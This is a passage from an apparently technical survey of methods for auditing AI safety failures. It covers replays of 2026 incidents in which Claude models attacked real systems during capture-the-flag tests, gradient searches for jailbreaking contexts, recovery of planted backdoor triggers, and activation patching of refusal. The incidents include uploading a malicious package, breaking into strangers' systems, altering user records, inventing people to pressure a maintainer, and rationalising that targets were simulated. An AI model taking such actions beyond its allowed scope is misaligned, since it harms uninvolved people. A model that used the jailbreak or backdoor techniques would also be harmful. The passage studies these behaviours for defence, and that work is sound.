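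A matched control replaces the element with neutral text of the same length, form and position. If e is the suspect element, m the control text and B the safety behaviour, the auditor estimates

P(B | m, x) − P(B | e, x)

instead of comparing e with nothing. To test "based in Tibet", for example, the auditor could use "based in Nepal" and several other places. One control is seldom enough, because the control may have an effect of its own.

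*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) used such controls to test whether mentioning an industry, such as nuclear power or healthcare, affects the security of generated code. Across six models, automated scanners flagged 14.0% of programs written from neutral prompts and 11.4% from industry prompts. The difference was not statistically significant, and the prompts also differed in ways other than industry. All of the neutral prompts but none of the industry prompts specified the function's inputs and gave an example of its use. In three of the nine tasks, the two kinds of prompt also asked for programs that did different things.

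The researchers therefore made matched prompts that kept the original task and changed only the vocabulary, such as replacing "database" with "patient DB". The scanners flagged 13.2% of the resulting programs, so the vocabulary made almost no difference. The researchers also wrote placebo prompts about online shopping and education that matched the industry prompts in style and length. The scanners flagged 10.5% of the programs from these prompts, which suggests that whatever lowered the rate was unrelated to critical infrastructure. When the researchers adjusted for prompt length, the estimated effect of industry changed direction but remained insignificant.

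Industry prompts appeared to reduce flaws in two of the nine tasks. But in those two tasks, the prompts also changed what the model had to do, so the improvement may have come from the changed task rather than the industry.

Deletion at scale has a less obvious problem. In *The Language of Security*, Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) removed one phrase at a time from 150 coding prompts, producing 4,320 variants for each of three programming languages. Most deletions made little difference. In Python, however, the code was vulnerable more often when the deleted phrase came later in the prompt. For Qwen 2.5, the rate was 57% for deletions from the second sentence and 100% for deletions from the sixth. They conclude that late phrases carry information critical for security.

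But only prompts with at least six sentences can have a phrase removed from the sixth. These longer prompts may describe riskier programs, in which case their code would be vulnerable whatever the researchers removed. Cicalese and colleagues compared the variants missing a phrase from the sixth sentence with all the others, most of which were missing one from an earlier sentence and often came from shorter prompts. Comparing each variant with its own original would show whether the deletion or the prompt made the code vulnerable.

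Controls can't reveal the effect of an element that the auditor never thought to test. Deletion is less prone to this problem because it starts from a context already known to fail, and the auditor only has to divide it sensibly. For example, a persona spread over several sentences can survive the removal of any one of them. With addition, the auditor has to supply the candidates. CrowdStrike chose political words because political bias was fairly easy to anticipate in a Chinese model, and its 121 configurations cover little else. The test would have missed a date format or the name of a software library, even if it weakened the code more than any of the political words did.

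## Replaying agent incidents with edited evidence

Deletion, addition and factorial designs suit a context that an auditor can write out and divide into parts. An agent may take hundreds of actions on one task, and by the end most of its context consists of tool outputs and its own earlier reasoning, which nobody could have written in advance. After a failure, however, the auditor has a transcript of everything that led up to it and can rerun the model from any point with one piece of evidence changed.

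### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during capture-the-flag exercises. In these exercises, a model must break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The filters that normally block hacking were off, as is standard in such tests.

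Claude Mythos 5 read in the exercise material that someone at the fictional target regularly installed a particular Python package. No such package existed yet, and the model uploaded a malicious one under that name to PyPI, the real public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, apparently all run by security companies that scan new packages. One system leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the company's live database.

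An unreleased research model lost its target when the practice machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It then broke into neighbouring systems that belonged to strangers, and stopped when it recognised a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, then downloaded and altered the company's user records. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but the abort command did not work. It tried to give up seven more times, and also broke into a stranger's system.

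The UK institute had a similar incident in July, although it had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to accept the code.

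### How a replay works

The auditor cuts the transcript just before a decision and edits something the model has recently seen, such as a tool output, a user message or the opening of its own reasoning. The auditor then runs the model many times from each of the original and edited transcripts and compares how often it takes the action of interest. This is called resampling, and it amounts to a contrastive pair with a very long shared context. If the replay continues past one action, another model writes plausible tool outputs, because sending the commands to real systems could repeat the harm.

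Replaying an incident takes much less compute than waiting for the failure to happen again. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs, and only one of those became the GitHub attack. But a replay cannot show how often a model would reach the point where the replay starts. The baseline failure rate is also likely to be high, because the auditor chose a point where the model went wrong.

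### Evidence that changed words but not actions

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet by showing separate instances of the model each tool output from its run, one at a time. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run itself, Mythos 5 clearly treated new evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation after 72% and did not address the question after the other 27%.

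The separate instances had to answer a question that the model in the run could ignore. That explains little of the gap, because when the model did take a position in the run, it still favoured reality less than 2% of the time. It matters more that the separate instances had not read the instructions. A model with good reason to expect a simulation should need more evidence before it changes its mind. By Bayes' rule,

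odds that the system is real = prior odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ,

where each L is how many times likelier an output is on a real system than on a simulated one. Starting from odds of 1 to 1,000, ten independent outputs that are each twice as likely on a real system bring the odds to about even. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. The outputs were not independent, though, since a thorough enough simulation would reproduce all of them, and that was roughly how the model explained them. The comparison shows that context changed how Mythos 5 read the evidence, but it does not prove that the reading was unreasonable.

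The replays tested whether the model acted differently depending on whether it took the target to be real or fake. Anthropic cut the transcript at action 67, where the model was about to commit to uploading the package, and let it continue for five turns. The researchers edited what the model had just seen, adding signs of a real system, such as certificate information, in some replays and signs of a fake one in others. With the signs of a real system, the model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. Its rate of actions outside the exercise stayed near 45% in all three conditions. In replays from action 58, before the model had done anything harmful, the rate was between 74% and 89%, and the edits again made no clear difference.

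Adding a single unambiguous line had a much larger effect. When the tool output began by stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of these replays, it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead. The model would therefore avoid a target if it was clearly told the target was real, but not if it had only said itself that the target might be real, which is a poor rule when a mistake harms strangers.

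Questioning the model gave similar results. When it admitted a small chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in 7%. It also acknowledged harm more often when the researchers described its answer as a private note that the operators would not read (27%, compared with 13%). These answers depended a good deal on wording, so they are weaker evidence than the replays.

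### A reminder that wore off

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 continued partly because it had already started. To test this, the researchers inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope and that the model should not interact with any others. They placed it at different distances before the point where the model had to act.

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays that stopped |
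|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 0 | 90% |

The largest fall came with the first intervening turn. All the percentages are multiples of five, which would fit 20 replays per condition. With that many, the fall from 90% to 40% would be very unlikely by chance, but the differences between 55%, 45% and 40% could easily be due to chance. The researchers saw the same pattern in the internal model and in Opus 4.7.

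When a reminder is three turns old, the model has also read three turns in which it continued despite the reminder. Those turns may set a precedent that the model follows, like the forged replies that made MiniMax M2.5 answer the login question. Alternatively, the model may give more weight to whatever it read last. A matched control could separate these explanations by filling the three turns with harmless activity of the same length. If the reminder still lost its effect, the cause would be its age rather than the model's conduct.

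The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it settled on the upload plan, it acknowledged that they might in nearly 90% of its answers. By action 250 this had fallen to about 15%, even though the model had seen much more evidence that it was on the real internet.

Long runs are too big for a model's context, so a summary periodically replaces the full record, a step called compaction. Mythos 5's rate of acknowledging harm fell to nearly zero after the first summary, then jumped to about 40% after the second. The initial drop suggests that the detailed record of its own actions was not the only thing keeping the model from acknowledging harm, since removing that record should then have helped. The content the summary keeps probably matters more than how much of the record it removes.

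### Missing belief and missing permission

The internal research model's behaviour depended much more on whether it took its surroundings to be real. In the original run, it stopped after recognising a real company's name. It backed off within ten turns in only 5.5% of replays from that point, which suggests that the original outcome was partly luck. When the researchers made the company's details look fictional, the model never backed off.

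The researchers also wrote the opening of the model's reasoning for it. The model stopped every time the opening said the situation was real and continued every time it said the situation was simulated. A neutral opening gave 14%. The neutral opening is the better baseline for the other two because it shows how much the interruption itself contributed. An imposed belief is also stronger than anything the model would ordinarily conclude from evidence, so these results show that the belief could control the behaviour, but not how often evidence would produce the belief. When the researchers replayed the period in which the model had investigated the question, it wrongly concluded 75% of the time that the internet was simulated.

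Anthropic points out that a 5.5% chance of stopping may still be enough to end an attack. If each stretch of ten turns gave an independent 5.5% chance, the model would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 turns and an 82% chance within 300. But if the model carried the same reasoning from one stretch to the next, it might never stop, and the replays were too short to determine which would happen.

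Opus 4.7, by contrast, said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission, when asked during the attack. It seems to have assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. The researchers therefore edited both the evidence about whether the company was real and the evidence about whether the model had permission.

| Added to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to get past a login | Total |
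|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| Registration record of an established business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| Banner on the system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| User message forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Proof that the situation was real had no effect because the model already accepted that it was. The banner and the message worked because they contradicted the belief the model was acting on. An auditor who had tried only the edit that affected the internal model would have concluded that Opus 4.7 ignored evidence.

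Opus 4.7 could also have worked this out by itself. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not. In the replays, questions of ownership or permission came up in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

### Sixteen corrections

In October, the UK institute published its own replay of the GitHub attack in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers cut the run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and edited the compaction summary from which it would continue. The original summary misleadingly used words such as "persona" for real people. The researchers replaced these with neutral terms, then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the traffic went to the live internet, that the project's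 maintainers were outside the authorised targets, that the attack would affect real people, and that it would not lead to the flag.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays with the full set of clarifications. (A true rate below 89% would produce this result less than 5% of the time.) With about four clarifications, it already described the attack as harmful and out of scope more than half the time when asked. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which included a request to undo what the model had already done, reduced the attacks to 3 out of 25.

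This result differs from Anthropic's, where one plain line ended the original plan, but the two tests also put the information in different places. Anthropic's line was in a new tool output, while the clarifications were scattered through a long summary that still contained the attack plan and a ranked list of next steps. Järviniemi and colleagues also acknowledge that instructions about scope normally come from the system prompt or the user. The model may give less weight to a line in its own notes.

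Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including Mythos 5, often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. But when the question was only whether the maintainer was real, Järviniemi and colleagues found a clear gap between answers and actions only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. An auditor who wants to establish what a model knows by questioning it should therefore ask several questions.

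The researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn of the replayed attack. As the attack went on, the model said more often that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking the maintainer would help with the task. All 16 clarifications were in the summary throughout. The researchers also had another model, Claude Opus 5, assess the tool outputs from the 25 runs without seeing Mythos 5's reasoning. Opus 5 judged that the outputs counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, made no difference in 6 and supported a link in 1. New evidence therefore does not explain the change in Mythos 5's answers.

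Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model tends towards conclusions that let it carry on. They also counted 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the view that the maintainer was simulated. This one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real and arguments for the false conclusion were more likely to look invalid. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did in the same situation, which is more informative.

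### Simulated replies and readings of activations

If a model says during a replay that its surroundings are simulated, it is right. The original question was why Mythos 5 said this when it was wrong, and a replay with invented tool outputs cannot fully reproduce that situation. The extent of the problem varies by model. Mythos 5 considered whether its tool outputs were simulated in 9% of the replayed GitHub runs. In a broader set of simulated challenges, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool outputs were fabricated in 89% of runs, and the institute left it out of the main replay analysis.

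Both teams also used language models to classify the results. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, such as the 45% for Mythos 5.

The evidence from inside the model is much weaker. Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into short written explanations. Of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, 44 (19%) had explanations indicating that the environment was real. A second tool, which compares activations with those that usually precede a given word, found signs of doubt at 11.6% of positions in sentences about the simulation, compared with 8.2% in matched text.

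These results fit the idea that the model had doubts it did not write down. But the first tool's output can include fabrications, and the difference found by the second is small. The researchers also looked for signs of rationalisation in 2,430 answers in which the model called its environment simulated and its actions harmless. They found stable signs in 103 (4%), but even these don't necessarily show that the model was insincere. "Building a justification for continuing" might well be an accurate description of the activations of any model writing an argument for continuing, sincere or not. Anthropic treats the internal evidence as inconclusive.

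### What removed the caution

The most obvious explanation for why the models kept going is the statement that the exercise was a simulation. There is good evidence for this in the internal research model, which never stopped when made to believe it was in a simulation and always stopped when made to believe it was not. The evidence is weaker for Mythos 5. Making it write that the target might be real did not change its actions, and it attacked the GitHub project under a system prompt that described a hacking competition without mentioning a simulation or a closed network. The two Opus models did not rely on the idea of a simulation at all. Anthropic's edits to the Mythos 5 run changed tool outputs and added messages but left the original statement in place, so they do not test what the model would have done without it.

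The lack of a permitted solution probably mattered more at the start. When Anthropic told the internal model that it could end an impossible task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its target. Later, when it was debating whether the internet was real, it took the same offer within ten turns only 40% of the time. The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up before it attacked anyone. In the UK tests, some instructions prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs.

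An impossible task can also give a model an argument for going further. About a third of Mythos 5's answers about the maintainer included the claim that the exercise had to be solvable, so the designers must have intended this route. That argument is circular, but a model that has run out of permitted options can easily produce it.

AISI found that agents sometimes acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended, so a missing solution is not necessary. Anthropic thinks uploading a package may even have been the intended solution to Mythos 5's exercise, had the repository been simulated. The offer to the internal model also changed two things at once, giving the model a way out and promising that it would not suffer for taking it. A model might accept such an offer even if the task could be solved.

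The model's own earlier actions best explain why it did not stop. This explanation fits the reminder's fading effect and the model's growing certainty that the maintainer was simulated, even as the evidence pointed the other way. XenoSpectrum likewise reports that recognising harm early reduced attacks, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. However, earlier harm cannot explain the first harmful step. In the institute's broader test, 100 simulated challenges each began with a summary of failed attempts to solve them, and Mythos 5 then tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs.

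A record of harmful actions does not remove every model's caution. When Anthropic gave other models the Mythos 5 transcript up to just before the upload plan, Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 declined to proceed on the next turn every time, while Mythos 5 declined about 23% of the time. But Opus 5 almost always proceeded when given the internal model's transcript. Järviniemi and colleagues also could not rule out that newer models behaved better in some tests because they recognised them as tests of alignment.

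The most likely explanation is that the models turned to outside targets because their attempts kept failing and they had no accepted way to quit, and that each step then made the next one easier. Mythos 5 used the simulation as an excuse, and Opus 4.7 used supposed authorisation in much the same way. A factorial replay could test this. The auditor would keep or delete the simulation statement, provide or withhold a permitted solution, and keep the model's earlier attacks or replace them with harmless work of equal length. Replaying each of the eight combinations 25 times would take 200 runs, slightly fewer than the 225 that the UK institute ran for each model.

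## Generating contexts with gradients and recovering planted triggers

A replay starts from a failure that has already happened. If there hasn't been one, the auditor has to produce the context. An auditor with white-box access can calculate which changes to a text would push the model towards the failure.

### Scoring every swap

The calculation uses gradients. A gradient measures how much a slight change to each number in the input would change a score, and a single backward pass through the model computes the whole gradient. Developers use the same technique to adjust a model's weights during training.

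Let f(t) be a score for a text t, such as how likely the model is to begin its answer by agreeing. The model reads each token v as a vector e(v). If gᵢ is the gradient of f with respect to the vector at position i, then replacing the token tᵢ with v should change the score by about

(e(v) − e(tᵢ)) · gᵢ.

For a text of 36 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, one pass gives estimates for 3.6 million swaps. These estimates are rough, because a gradient describes tiny changes and swapping a token is a large one. The search therefore uses them only to make a shortlist. It runs the model on a few hundred of the most promising swaps, keeps the best, and repeats from the new text.

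This method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Such searches often produce gibberish because the score does not favour readable text.

### Adding fluency to the score

Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), introduced in *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024), adds a term for fluency. It looks for a text of n tokens that maximises

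f(t) + (λ/n) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. The average of −log p is the text's cross-entropy, which is low when the text is predictable. The weight λ determines how much fluency counts.

Suppose one text has a target score of 10 and a cross-entropy of 9, and another has a target score of 7 and a cross-entropy of 4. With λ = 0.5 the totals are 5.5 and 5, so the less fluent text scores higher. With λ = 1 the totals are 1 and 3, and the order reverses. EPO keeps the best text for each of several values of λ, so the auditor can choose between texts with stronger effects and texts that are easier to read.

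Fluent contexts are more likely than gibberish to come up in ordinary use, and they give a person a better idea of what caused the failure and which similar texts might cause it too. A developer can also block much of the gibberish by rejecting inputs with high perplexity.

EPO changes one token at a time, so it can get stuck when a better sentence requires several changes that would each make things worse alone. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *ContextBench*, tested two ways around this. In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o reads the candidates every 50 rounds and writes more natural versions and new guesses, which the gradient search then refines. EPO-Inpainting pauses every 15 rounds and keeps the quarter of the tokens that contribute most to the score, along with a random quarter of the others. LLaDA, a model that can predict missing words from the text on both sides, fills in the rest.

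Cross-entropy is an imperfect measure of fluency. Five people rated 80 of the ContextBench sentences, and their ratings agreed closely with it (a rank correlation of 0.94). But Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), who also devised EPO, noticed in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that optimised text reads worse than ordinary text of the same perplexity. The search favours text that the measure wrongly scores as fluent, just as it can favour text that a judge scores wrongly.

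### Useful and nonsensical solutions

ContextBench contains 715 tasks. In 205 of them, the goal is to produce a text that strongly activates a chosen feature. In another 500, it is to rewrite a sentence in a short story so that the model expects a different word later on. In the last ten, it is to find a trigger planted in a model. The main comparisons for the feature and story tasks count only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, roughly the range of human writing.

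On the features, EPO and both variants beat GPT-4o in at least 97% of comparisons, even though GPT-4o had a description of each feature and examples that activated it. EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO on 60% of features and lost on 37%. GPT-4o failed on one feature because it followed a misleading published description, while the gradient search showed that the feature responded mostly to the number 1.

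GPT-4o did best on the stories, beating plain EPO in 87.5% of them and EPO-Assist in 83.3%, but it had the advantage of being given the target word. Gradients seem most useful when the target is something inside the model that is hard to describe in words.

Some of the solutions were nonsense. One task was to make the model expect economists to call a politician's healthcare plan "rash" instead of "sound". EPO produced a meaningless sentence containing "shingles" and "fever", which made "rash" more likely in the sense of a skin condition. In another story, EPO added "however" after a sentence about new locks and an alarm, and the expected word changed from "secure" to "vulnerable". In a sample of 20 stories, EPO and GCG each put the target word into the sentence 8 times, and EPO-Assist did so twice.

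These solutions scored well without being what the researchers wanted, because the score rewarded the word "rash" whatever it meant. Searches for jailbreaks have the same weakness when they reward responses that open by agreeing. Straznickas and colleagues forced Llama-2 to begin its response by agreeing to a harmful request, but the model then generated a claim to be only joking and a refusal. A nonsense solution can still be informative, because if a word activates a feature whatever the word means, the feature probably doesn't stand for the concept in its label.

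### Ten models with known triggers

A planted trigger is a phrase or condition that training has tied to a hidden change of behaviour. Models with planted triggers, like the models that Anthropic built with unusual behaviours, are good for testing search methods because researchers know what was planted and can tell what a search has missed.

Three of ContextBench's ten models give wrong answers to science questions when the context contains a password of one, two or three words. Another does so when a system log contains signs that someone is auditing it. A fifth repeats a hateful sentence when given news headlines from 2023, which stand in for a date after the model's release. The other five stop refusing harmful requests when the prompt contains a phrase of 5 to 11 tokens. Graham and colleagues gave the search the hidden behaviour but not the trigger. They report trigger recovery only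 for plain EPO and GCG.

| Trigger | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| One-word password | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Two-word password | 0% | 0% |
| Three-word password | 0% | 0% |
| Signs of an audit | 0% | 0% |
| Headlines from 2023 (resemblance out of 10) | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Phrases that remove refusal | None | Not reported |

The researchers checked 50 texts from each method, so the difference on the one-word password is only one or two texts. EPO's score on the headlines is low, but some of its texts mentioned the war in Ukraine, the Russian opposition leader Navalny or AI chips. Someone reading several of them might guess that the trigger involved recent news.

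The search also found texts that produced wrong answers without the trigger. Some added a second question before the real one or gave the model a different task. One phrase about Japanese women and strength made a model answer incorrectly for no obvious reason.

The choice of target may have been a bigger problem than the search. Graham and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise the audit condition from the model's activations, then used EPO to maximise the classifier's score. The resulting texts made the model answer wrongly nearly 100% of the time. But training the classifier required examples of the trigger, which an auditor looking for an unknown trigger would not have.

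### No slope to follow

Gradient search depends on small improvements. If each correct word of a three-word password raised the score slightly, the search could find the words one at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, this would take at most 3 × 100,000 = 300,000 tests, even without gradients. If the score rises only when all three words are in place, a text with two correct words scores no higher than a text with none. There are 100,000³ = 10¹⁵ possible combinations, and the gradient does not narrow them down because it describes only the effect of small changes to the current text. The search then follows other changes that raise the score, often towards a nonsense solution.

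The hardest triggers to find are therefore rare and precise, but many planted triggers are less precise than they look. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested random fragments of a five-token trigger. In the smallest model, a single token set off the hidden behaviour about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. The researchers point out that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses, which would leave a search no partial responses to follow.

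Gradients can also lead a search away from the planted trigger. In a 2023 competition, teams received models with 1,000 planted triggers, each tied to one of 100 outputs. Straznickas and colleagues used GCG to produce all 100 outputs, but no team identified the undisclosed triggers. On a measure of similarity to the true triggers, random guesses scored about 14–16% and no team exceeded 17%. When Straznickas and colleagues started the search from a true trigger in one of the final models, it moved to a better-scoring text about two-thirds of the time.

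### Finding triggers without climbing

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find phrases planted in five versions of Llama-2-7B, which ContextBench later reused. Each version had a different phrase that removed its refusals. Training on a phrase shifts the vectors of its tokens, and all five models had started out identical, so the top two of the 12 entries narrowed the search by looking for tokens whose vectors differed most between models. For four of the models, the winning team reduced a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates. The runner-up found one phrase exactly and another except for its exclamation mark.

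On one model, the winning team used gradients instead and found a string that produced more harmful answers than the planted phrase, though the two had no tokens in common. An attacker could use this string, but an auditor would still not know the planted phrase. Comparing vectors avoids this problem but requires several copies of a model with different triggers, which auditors seldom have.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner needs only one copy of the model and no gradients. It relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples that taught them the trigger. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally precedes a user's message and generates 510 continuations with different sampling settings. It then collects strings that recur and tests each one for signs of a trigger. When a trigger is present, attention from the rest of the prompt to the trigger is low, the output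 becomes more predictable, and the output differs from what the model would normally write. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed sentence and five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, a result consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. In one of the coding models, the recovered string did not resemble the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

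The scanner doesn't need the missing slope because it gets the trigger from the model itself. That works only if the model has memorised the trigger, and the study dealt mainly with fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that instead finds text related to the trigger. On a model with a trigger containing the word "deployment", it ranked phrases about deployment first. None of these phrases set off the behaviour, but they would give an auditor a good idea of what to try next.

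A trigger can also leave traces in the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports recovering a token of the trigger in 14 of 14 small models without running them. Recovery fell to 0 of 16 when the attacker planted the backdoor without changing the layers the method reads and filled those layers with other content. In the eight models where this content was noise, the trigger still worked every time.

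### Recognising a poisoned model

Hughes, Xing and colleagues released about 800 models with planted triggers in *ToxScreen* (July 2026). They assumed an auditor who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. Gradient search never recovered a trigger under these conditions and instead found general-purpose jailbreaks.

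A much simpler method did better. The researchers added each of about 24,000 random tokens, and the trigger, to some 150 prompts and ranked these candidates by how often they produced the hidden behaviour. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But this test relied on the researchers including the trigger among the candidates. That is reasonable for a one-token trigger, because an auditor could test the whole vocabulary, but there are too many possible phrases to test them all.

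The ranking also failed when a model was generally easy to break. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, half of the random tokens removed refusals at least 53% of the time. In a version of Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked 345th.

To separate triggers from ordinary jailbreaks, the researchers examined how refusal depends on the weights. Let B be the strength of the refusal signal, θ a set of weights in the later layers and x the input. The second derivative

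M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

describes how the influence of those weights on refusal changes with the input. If σ is a measure of the size of M, each candidate string c gets the ratio

ρ(c) = σ(with c) / σ(without c).

The idea is that a planted trigger bypasses the weights that normally produce refusals, so the ratio falls, whereas an ordinary jailbreak only weakens their output. Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. The study's methods section gives a different cut-off, 0.70, so the filter needs testing on new models with the cut-off fixed beforehand. In a shorter account of the work, Hughes and colleagues report that a scan combining the ratio with the refusal signal recovered 42% of triggers.

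They also suggest treating a model that is unusually easy to jailbreak as suspicious, even if nobody can find a trigger. This is a sensible warning sign, but harmless training can also make a model easier to jailbreak. Yong and Bach's models became much more compliant after training on mathematics and code, with no trigger involved.

### Planted and natural conditions

Planted triggers may teach auditors little about disabling contexts that nobody planted. Hughes and colleagues call their own attacks unrealistic in many ways, and the training often damages a model so much that nobody would release it. They also expect the most dangerous triggers to depend on what a model understands about its situation rather than on a particular token.

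Two studies of models trained to switch from English to French at a planted phrase differ in how artificial they make such triggers seem. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that the trigger used some of the attention components that normally represent the output language. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that the trigger's signal travelled through the middle layers along a separate direction from the model's usual language signal. Both findings can be true, since the same components can carry signals in different directions, but an auditor who monitored only the usual direction would miss the trigger.

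Natural conditions may be easier to find in one respect, because nobody has trained the model to respond to them precisely. In ToxScreen, a trigger based on phrases for Joe Biden also worked with phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. More texts meet a broad condition, but that doesn't guarantee that a search can approach it gradually. ContextBench's audit condition was also broad, but Graham and colleagues suspect that a text needed several suitable words together to meet it.

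In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues argue that conditions defined by meaning model natural failures better than arbitrary strings do. They trained one model to give a fixed refusal whenever a prompt mentioned fruit. They used gradients to calculate which internal features would make that response more likely, and the top two were about fruit and harvests. Related methods recovered a trigger that combined fruit with snow sports. In a blind test, one researcher worked out that a colleague's trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language.

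The methods failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The researchers looked for what made it warn people about bananas, but found no feature related to peanuts. They also tried to recover the idea of Mars from an unmodified Llama model's answer "Phobos and Deimos", the planet's two moons. The simplest method found a related feature in only one of the three layers they tested, along with several irrelevant features.

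The fixed responses may have made the planted triggers easier to find. A model that always gives the same sentence provides an exact target for the gradient, while a warning about bananas can be worded in many ways. Qin and colleagues could not tell whether natural conditions are inherently harder to recover or their methods were too weak.

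## Activation patching to locate where refusal is lost

Once an auditor with white-box access has found a context that disables refusal, they can use *activation patching* to investigate what the context changed inside the model. They copy internal activations from one run of the model into another and see how the output changes.

For refusal, the auditor needs a plain request that the model refuses and a jailbroken version that it answers. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the usual procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The auditor runs the model on the plain request and stores its activations. The auditor then runs the jailbroken version, overwrites the activations at one place with the stored ones, and lets the computation continue. The place can be the whole residual-stream vector at one token and layer, or something as small as a single feature. Repeating this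 for every layer and token shows where a patch restores refusal.

To compare patches, the auditor gives each run a refusal score S, such as the logarithm of the odds that the answer opens with a refusal. The normalised effect of a patch is

(S_patched − S_jailbreak) / (S_original − S_jailbreak).

Suppose the score is +4 for the plain request, −2 for the jailbreak and +2.5 after the patch. The jailbreak lowered the score by 6 and the patch raised it by 4.5, so the patch recovered 0.75 of the lost refusal. A value of 0 means no effect, 1 means full recovery, and a negative value means the patch made refusal less likely still. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, uses the same kind of scale.

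The choice of score affects the result. If S is the log odds of refusal, its three values correspond to refusal probabilities of 98%, 12% and 92%. With probability as the score, the same patch recovers 0.93. Both figures are correct, but auditors should not compare maps made with different scores.

### Restoring refusal and breaking it

The auditor can also patch the other way, copying activations from the jailbroken run into the refused one to see what breaks refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions provide different evidence. As with deleting and adding parts of a context, each direction can miss components that the other finds, so the auditor should try both. For example, if refusal requires two components and the jailbreak has disabled both, restoring just one does not bring back the refusal, but breaking either one in the refused run stops it.

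When a patch disrupts one component, backup components may compensate for much of the lost effect, so an important component can appear to matter little.

A patch in a late layer can restore refusal without showing where the jailbreak removed it, so small patches in early layers are more informative. By layer 20, the residual stream contains the results of all the earlier layers, and copying it from the run where the model refused copies those results too. In the extreme case, copying the whole vector at the last token after the last layer always reproduces the first word of the refusal, because the model predicts that word from this vector alone.

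The auditor can rule out some token positions without an experiment. These models process text from left to right, so added text cannot change the activations at earlier tokens. A jailbreak suffix therefore cannot change the activations for the request before it, and prefilling the start of the model's answer cannot change those for any of the prompt. A persona placed before the request can change the activations at every token after it.

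### The refusal direction and the harm signal

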